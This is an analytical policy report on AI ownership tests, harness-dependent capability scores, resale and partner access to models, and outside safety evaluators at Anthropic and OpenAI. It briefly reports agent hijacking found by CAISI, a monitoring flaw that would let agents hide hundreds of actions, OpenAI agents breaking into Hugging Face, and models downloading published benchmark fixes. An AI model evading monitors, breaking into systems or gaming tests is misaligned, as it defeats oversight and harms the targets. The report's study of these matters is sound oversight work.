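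When Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their relationship in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered new work first and disclosed a stake in OpenAI of about 27%, counting convertible interests as shares. That is a little over half of what the Affiliates Rule on exports would require. It would be just above the 25% threshold in American banking law, but only if it carried an equal share of the votes. So the two companies might count as one under the banking test but would remain separate under the Affiliates Rule.

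The CMA's finding is a limited guide to AI law because merger law depends on a change in who controls a company. Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, so the CMA had to decide whether it had since gained control. A law on AI developers could instead be based on how much influence Microsoft has now. Vaithyanathan's evidence therefore shows a gap in merger law that a control test in another law need not have.

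Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a smaller AI developer, is harder to classify by ownership. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its models without buying the company. According to Vaithyanathan, the UK authority reviewed the deal and cleared it on its merits, while a European Union procedure closed without a review. Brazil's authority ordered a merger review because it considered the deal similar in substance to an ordinary acquisition. But in 2026 it decided that Google's deal with Character.AI, which also moved staff and licensed technology, fell outside merger law.

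A control test may work no better than an ownership percentage in this case, because Microsoft had little reason to control Inflection once the researchers had moved. Their later work is done at Microsoft, so a measure of Microsoft's staff or spending would include it. But the research Inflection had already paid for would appear in Microsoft's spending only through the licence fee, so a yearly spending test could understate what a developer gains from such a deal.

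### Certainty and reach

A lower ownership threshold would capture more partnerships. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether its own threshold should be below 50%. A 25% threshold would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but it would also cover a similar stake held by a financial investor that took no part in research. It would still miss a cloud company that owned 10% of a lab and supplied all of its machines.

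A test of control can consider the whole relationship, but its result is harder to predict. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between the factors that give a company material influence and those that give it control. Vaithyanathan wants regulators to be able to act on dependence that falls short of control, but concedes that a standard broad enough to allow this would also catch ordinary investments. The state AI laws have some of the same uncertainty because they leave "control" undefined.

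The threshold should depend on the consequences of treating two companies as one. If Parent would have to answer for Lab's safety procedures, the test should require that Parent can change them. A cloud company with a 27% stake may influence a lab heavily and still be unable to make it delay a release. Combining the two companies' spending could also be misleading, because the cloud company may run a rival lab. If Lab would only have to disclose its investors and main suppliers, a much broader test is reasonable, because including a harmless investor does little damage.

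The Affiliates Rule already separates these consequences to some extent. Ownership of 50% triggers automatic restrictions. Control without 50% ownership does not, but a large minority stake or shared directors are warning signs that an exporter must investigate, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. The agency can also add a company to the Entity List by name, whatever its ownership. An AI regulator could similarly treat companies as one automatically at 50% ownership, require developers to report large minority investors and exclusive contracts, and decide difficult cases individually. Developers would know in advance when the automatic rule applied, but they might not be able to predict the individual decisions.

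For computing power, the United States has gone beyond ownership and control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule restricts much of the offshore renting that export controls still allowed in early 2026, but it makes an exception for systems that recommend products or social media posts.

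The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the machines among them.

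National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing power obtained through an intermediary. If Lab were a Chinese company and rented Cloud's machines through Reseller, the rule could apply even if none of the three owned a share in another. Ownership still matters for identifying the customer, and exporters are expected to keep records of whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a data centre's customers. But whether the rule applies depends on the amount of computing power provided, and that amount doesn't depend on who owns the data centre.

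## What does a developer miss when partners and resellers run its models?

The US rule on remote access traces computing power through intermediaries to the company that uses it, but AI developers cannot always trace their own models this way. A developer tests a model before release, using software it has chosen. Other firms then build the model into their products and sell them to customers the developer may never deal with. These firms may draw stronger capabilities from the model than the developer's tests did, and the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

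### What another firm can add

A model needs a harness to carry out a long task. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, connects it to tools and controls what information is carried over from earlier steps. Developers make their own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and many customers write others.

Tools let a model do things it can't do by producing text alone. ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes reasoning tests, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games in a partner's harness that let it write and run code. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote its own route-finding programs and, for the more complex games, small software libraries. A tool can also raise a score without making the model better at the task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe early runs of a coding test in which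 models from DeepSeek and Qwen could use the web. The models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

Instructions can supply expertise, such as the order in which a specialist would check measurements. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's parameters. A company with years of its own records can train the model on them if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service or has published the weights. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers is based on the compute used for such training, so a firm that adds only tools and instructions stays far below the threshold.

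Extra running time matters most when the user can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. A customer who pays for 50 tries will therefore probably get a solution to a problem that a developer, trying once, would probably record as a failure. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model may fail the same problem every time for the same reason. Letting a single attempt run longer also has limits. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

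### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is the set of games that ARC Prize used for the test with code. The games come without instructions, so a model must work out the goal and the rules by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness at a cost of $24,200, and 100% in an adapted harness at a cost of $4,100. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces ARC Prize's announcement of both scores. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 100% score.

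The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much the size of the gap depends on other settings. Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning:

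| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A tester using the standard harness at low effort would have reported less than a fifth of the score the model could reach with better memory. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of the later models support its explanation.

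The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore shows that the score depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI already used the adapted harness's features in ChatGPT and Codex, so this is not a case of a partner adding something the developer didn't know about. OpenAI knew more about its model's ability than a reader of the standard score did. ARC Prize deliberately uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapted one to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own features.

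The result is also weak evidence of how much a harness would add in other kinds of work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems. Because scores are capped at 100%, the test also cannot show how much more the adapted harness might have helped GPT-6.2 Astra on harder games.

### How much a better harness adds elsewhere

A biology study comes closer to the case of a partner that improves on the developer's own product. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 146 problems in analysing data on where genes are active within a tissue. It ran each problem three times in each of three harnesses: a basic one, Claude Code, and one from the researchers' own company, LatchBio.

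| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Problems solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.4% | 31.3–45.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 48.1% | 40.9–55.3% |
| LatchBio's own | 61.7% | 55.3–68.1% |

Opus 4.5 scored 13.6 points higher in LatchBio's harness than in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Replacing Opus 4.5 with the smaller Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code lowered the score by only three points. On checking data quality, the score rose from 30% in Claude Code to 56% in LatchBio's harness, but on one group of spatial problems the score was higher in Claude Code.

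The same company wrote the problems and the winning harness, so it may have designed the harness with those problems in mind. That makes 61.7% a poor estimate of what an average customer would gain, but still a fair indication of what a specialised firm can get from a model in its own field. A developer's general tests are most likely to miss that kind of gain.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compiles even larger gaps. On one set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in a harness made for programming and 34% in a general one. But different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the comparison cannot show which of their many differences mattered.

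Liu and Han doubt many of the reported gains. Most come from a single run of each harness, and repeated runs of one unchanged harness can differ by up to six points. Poor connections to the test may also have lowered some harnesses' scores. In one study they cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

In their own experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs without changing anything. No harness was consistently best. On the larger of their two sets of coding tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. On the smaller and harder set, switching harness changed the result for about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some differences were larger. With one model, a harness called OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points,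 apparently because it didn't resume answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, it led one of the other harnesses by 14 points.

Other researchers have found equally small harness effects in programming. Across the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice among three harnesses accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice among three models for 2.7%, and the task itself for 32%. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the length of task models could complete with their developers' harnesses and with METR's defaults. It found no significant advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for Codex with GPT-5.

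These results are consistent if a harness matters most when it supplies something that other harnesses lack. The coding harnesses in the smaller studies all let the model read files and run commands, which is most of what a programmer needs. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness left out most of the model's memory of its own reasoning, and a general coding harness may lack things a biologist would consider basic. A developer that tests its model on programming in a competent harness probably learns most of what its customers can achieve in programming, but it has much less reason to be confident about fields where customers have specialised tools and data.

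Some developers allow for such gains with a safety buffer, acting on test results some way below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose Lab had set its danger level at 60% on a test like SpatialBench and measured 48% in its own harness. With a 10-point buffer, Lab would not have acted, yet a partner with a harness as good as LatchBio's would have pushed the model's score above 60%. A 15-point buffer would have been enough, but Lab could hardly have known that without seeing the partner's results.

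Developers give little detail about how they choose a buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for explaining how its assessments account for later enhancements, and raised the questions of which enhancements the developer had tested and how it had forecast others. Lab could require large partners by contract to repeat certain tests in their own harnesses and report the scores, but it would still need to know who those partners were.

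### Who can see a request

A request can reach Lab's model by several routes, and what Lab can learn about the customer differs by route. Unless a contract gives Lab more information, this depends mostly on which company has the customer's account and which one runs the model.

When a customer buys directly from Lab, Lab has the account details and payment records, receives every request, and can close the account. Lab's own privacy terms limit how long it keeps the requests and who may read them. If Lab runs the model on machines rented from Cloud, Cloud doesn't need to know who the customer is.

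The position reverses when Cloud sells the model on its own platform, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Cloud then has the customer's account, runs the model and sends the bill. In its 2025 documentation for Bedrock, Amazon told customers that model makers had no access to customers' prompts or the service's logs. Many businesses want such a promise because their prompts may contain trade secrets or medical records. But without that access, Lab can't look for misuse itself and must rely on Cloud to do so. Lab may have a contractual right to ask Cloud to remove a customer, but it would first need a reason to suspect one.

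A partner's product puts another company between the developer and the people using its model. Suppose a software firm builds an assistant for accountants and sends all their requests to Lab through one account. Lab sees a single customer, so if it finds one abusive user, it may have to choose between asking the firm to act and cutting off every accountant. The firm could attach a fixed code to each user's requests, so that Lab could recognise a pattern in one user's requests without learning anyone's name.

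An authorised reseller finds its own customers and usually knows them best. Whether Lab receives their requests depends on where Reseller got its access. An illegal reseller hides its customers, sometimes behind accounts that look ordinary.

| Route to Lab's model | Who knows the customer | Who can log the requests | Who can cut off one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
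| Cloud's platform | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud |
| A partner's product, using Lab's service | The partner | The partner and Lab | The partner |
| Authorised reseller, using Lab's service | Reseller | Lab, and Reseller if requests pass through it | Reseller |
| Illegal resale of accounts with Lab | Perhaps only the illegal reseller | Lab, under the wrong name | The illegal reseller |

Routes can also combine. If the accountants' software runs on Cloud's platform and Reseller sells the subscriptions, Lab may see only the amount Cloud owes it each month. If Lab publishes its model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and Lab has no logs or accounts to inspect for those copies.

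Even direct sales don't guarantee that a developer knows its customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic counted about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 1,200 per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic could find the pattern because it could compare the accounts. If the same customer had spread the accounts over several clouds and resellers, each company would have seen only some of them.

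### Claude in a military system

The best-known case of a developer unable to say how a customer had used its model involves Maven, an AI military targeting system from the data-analysis company Palantir. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

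Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir told reporters there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

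Amodei's answer shows that a developer's chief executive may be unable to say, several months after a strike, whether the company's model contributed to the deaths. It doesn't show that Claude did contribute, or that nobody knows, since Palantir or the Pentagon may have complete records. But any measurement of harm that relied on Anthropic's own reports would have included nothing about Claude's role in the strike.

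Better access to logs would answer only part of the question. If an officer asked Claude to summarise a file, the log would contain the request and the summary, but someone reading it couldn't tell whether the officer believed the summary or whether the strike would have gone ahead without it. To find out, an investigator would have to interview the people involved and compare Claude's answers with the other intelligence they had. A military customer also has good reasons to keep its logs from a commercial supplier, so the investigator would probably have to work for the government.

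### Illegally resold access

With Maven, the developer at least knew which company had built the product, but an illegal reseller's customers may be unknown to everyone else in the chain.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. It explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software send requests to a model. In its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency said AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers reach more targets. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and the software gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

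The NCSC's explanation includes both open models and resold access but gives no figure for either, so a developer can't use it to work out how many attackers were using its model. That number affects any estimate of what tighter control would achieve. Closing illegal resellers would raise costs for some attackers, but others already use open models, and the rest could switch to them.

Resold access also distorts a developer's ordinary statistics. If 50 accounts secretly serve 5,000 people, the developer counts 50 customers and attributes all of the use to the countries and industries the account holders gave. Closing the accounts stops those requests, but the developer may learn nothing about the 5,000 people, who can buy access elsewhere.

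### Disclosing who owns the customers

The Atlantic Council wants policymakers to require every company in the chain of AI resellers and business customers to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or profit from it. This would go further than New York's law, which covers only the ownership of developers.

Its main example is sales in Singapore. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have bought AI services from OpenAI and Google through subsidiaries there, according to a Financial Times report that the Atlantic Council cites. The Pentagon lists the parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and export law doesn't forbid such sales to the subsidiaries. The developers set their own limits. Google permits its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid customers from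 training rival models on its models' answers. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against Singapore-based subsidiaries that trained models on Claude's answers.

The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council concludes that controls aimed at named companies and countries will fail in AI too, because a new subsidiary is easy to create.

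The comparison with spyware holds for subsidiaries but not for scale. In the spyware cases the seller was hiding from regulators, while in the AI cases the buyer is. Spyware companies also sell expensive products to a few customers, whereas a large AI developer and its resellers may serve millions. An ownership check that adds little to the cost of a spyware contract could therefore cost more than an AI subscription. If each check costs $200, the cost is negligible for a customer that spends $1 million a year, but it takes two-thirds of the revenue from one that spends $300. Cloud could spread the cost of software and lawyers over all its customers, but a small reseller could not, and might lose its business to Cloud as a result.

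The simplest remedy would exempt small accounts, which might well have included those in Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba, since they averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges each. A customer willing to open thousands of false accounts would also be willing to invent owners for them, so somebody would have to verify who owns each account.

Disclosure also reduces the privacy of beneficial owners. In a chain of resellers, several companies could hold the owners' names and perhaps their identity documents, and any of these companies might lose them in a data breach. The Atlantic Council also proposes tracking the officers and owners of restricted companies when they move to new firms. This would make it harder to reopen a restricted business under another name, but it could put an honest company under suspicion for hiring one of them.

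Resellers also have a commercial objection. If Reseller must tell Lab who its customers are, Lab can offer them the same model directly at a lower price. Reseller could instead keep the records itself and release them to a regulator, or to Lab when there is evidence that a particular customer has misused the model. This would also limit the loss of privacy, but investigators would have to wait for someone to notice the misuse.

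Knowing the owner changes little unless a rule or company policy depends on it. The Atlantic Council suggests starting from the Affiliates Rule, an export-control test for 50% ownership, which the government has suspended. But that rule relies on different lists from the Pentagon list that the Atlantic Council cites for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Lawmakers would first have to decide which owners should lose access to AI models.

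If they did, the proposal would work best for large business accounts and authorised resellers. A well-known company's subsidiary usually trades openly and spends far more than a check costs. The proposal would do much less about the resellers in the NCSC's report, which already operate illegally and are unlikely to file accurate forms. It also would not have helped Amodei answer the question about Maven, because the missing information was how the customer had used the model, not who the customer was.

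## Who answers for safety work done by outside firms?

Developers also depend on other companies for much of their safety work, and a single test can involve several of them. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial to test how much Claude could help people plan to obtain a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply specialists to AI companies, provided the participants, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded their plans. Anthropic then had to judge what the results meant for its model.

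### What developers delegate

Evaluations like this one are the best-documented kind of delegated safety work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work by itself, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computers.

Outside organizations often do red-teaming too. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two, which could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made both weaknesses useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked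 about half the time.

Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing firm Sama had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a safety filter for ChatGPT. Published lists of data sources rarely show such arrangements. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, includes "human annotation" among Anthropic's data sources, which could mean work by employees or contractors.

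Contractors also review content from real users. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contract workers read people's conversations with Meta's AI to rate its answers, and that some of the conversations contained personal details.

OpenAI has an agreement for Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, to help watch OpenAI's training runs for unwanted behaviour. Cloud platforms that sell a developer's model may also have to monitor the customers.

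In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's account of its risks. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for those plans.

### Paying, doing and deciding

An outside firm may pay for safety work, do it, or have the authority to act on its findings, but rarely has all three roles. Anthropic commissioned the bioweapons trial and decided how to respond to the result, while other firms did much of the work. The US government employs CAISI's staff, but only OpenAI could change ChatGPT Agent.

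Outside evaluators may not learn whether the developer has fixed what they found. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its AI agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

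Employees may also lack authority. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Bringing an evaluation in-house therefore doesn't ensure that anyone can act on a bad result.

Payment matters mainly because it can affect an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so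 large that one contract probably doesn't make it dependent. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

### What outsiders can add

The main arguments for delegating safety work are expertise and independence. CAISI's team combined specialists in ordinary computer security and in AI agents, and the attack it found required both kinds of expertise. An outsider also has less to lose from a delayed release, and its assessment can reassure people who don't trust the developer's own.

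But outside investigators are limited by the access they get. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged in their report that the agents they used had much worse judgement than human researchers.

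Delegation can also leave a risk that no one is responsible for checking. Suppose a lab hires a contractor to test a model for biological risks, and the contractor's staff notice that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. Their contract doesn't ask about hacking, so they leave it out of their report. The lab's managers read that the outside test went well and approve the release. The lab could have prevented this with a broader contract or a duty to report anything alarming, but only if it had thought to include one.

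A developer can keep final responsibility for safety even when outside firms do the testing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This makes clear who should answer for a bad decision, but the public can judge the decision only if it learns what the evaluators found.

### Counting staff and spending

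A developer that delegates much of its safety work can look careless if we count only its own employees, while a developer in a large group can look much better than it is. Suppose the following people work on the safety of Lab's models:

| Staff | People | Share of their time spent on Lab's models | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's safety team | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Contractor's testers | 60 | 50% | 30 |
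| Parent's security and policy staff | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| **Total** | **300** | | **90** |

Lab's own team of 40 does less than half of the work. A count for Parent's group would give 240, which is far too high because most of Parent's staff protect office networks or deal with governments on other subjects. It would also leave out Contractor. The figure of 90 is the best measure of the effort, but calculating it would require time records from three companies.

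Spending has similar problems. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It would be a mistake to credit Anthropic with the whole $2 billion, because Accenture might use its share to evaluate other companies' models. The total might also count some money twice if Accenture's investment includes fees from Anthropic.

Some outside work may cost the developer little or nothing. The US government employs CAISI's staff, for example, so a count of OpenAI's safety spending would leave out their salaries. Compute figures also miss this work, because the main counting rules don't count safety testing as training compute.

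### How a safety index treats groups and contractors

The *AI Safety Index* grades companies without counting their staff. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

Some companies in the index, such as Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, are parts of much larger groups, while Meta appears as a whole company. The index nevertheless credits Alibaba Cloud with safety work by the wider group, though it gave the company only a D−. It praises a "two-layered" approach that combines the team behind Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models with Alibaba's security team. This credit is reasonable if the security team actually protects the models, but Alibaba Cloud would then be credited for a resource that an independent start-up would have to build or buy.

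Outside work counts in a developer's favour in the index, which has separate indicators for independent reviews of a developer's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. OpenAI's use of outside testers helped it earn the top grade for risk assessment. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies which organisations they had commissioned to test a model and what risks those tests covered. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

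This approach describes delegated work better than a headcount does, because it records who tested what. But a list of respected testers doesn't show how much access they had or whether the developer acted on their findings. One company could list five testers that each had a week with a finished model, while another could list only one that spent months with its training records.

METR chose a wider boundary for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and Google took part as a whole, not as Google DeepMind. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The company-wide scope suits the risk METR was studying, that AI agents might act against the wishes of the company using them, because such agents could be working anywhere in the group.

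### METR at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators often needed a developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. After the summer review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

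In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's and have editorial freedom. But as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in negotiations, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

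Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it can make exceptions when the stakes justify them. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

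METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it has defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms are much stronger than those for Anthropic's newer evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval. Anthropic "works with independent evaluators" in all of these cases, so readers learn little from that statement about what any one evaluator can see or publish.

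### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four test or study AI models, but each has a different task. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the main terms:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
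| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Can publish, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some staff | No public results about models used only internally |
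| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Anthropic has the same number of METR staff, but a count of embedded evaluators would not show the restrictions on Apollo's team. The team can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

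Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find a record of the outage or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't redact information merely because a finding is unfavourable.

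These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI defends them by saying that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The agreements still give outsiders more access than they usually had before, including to unreleased models and training records. Their biggest gap is that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, whereas METR can report on Anthropic's practices.

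Goodfire acts more like a supplier than an auditor, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone ahead, the same people could have done the same monitoring while employed by an OpenAI affiliate, and OpenAI would have had one fewer outside assessor.

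By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had transcripts, monitors, contact with staff and data from the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more.

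Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Apollo agreed to examine four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from part of one training run might help with the first question but would reveal little about internal use. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would be useful evidence about OpenAI's openness but wouldn't answer the questions about its models.

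### The White House accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements partly as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

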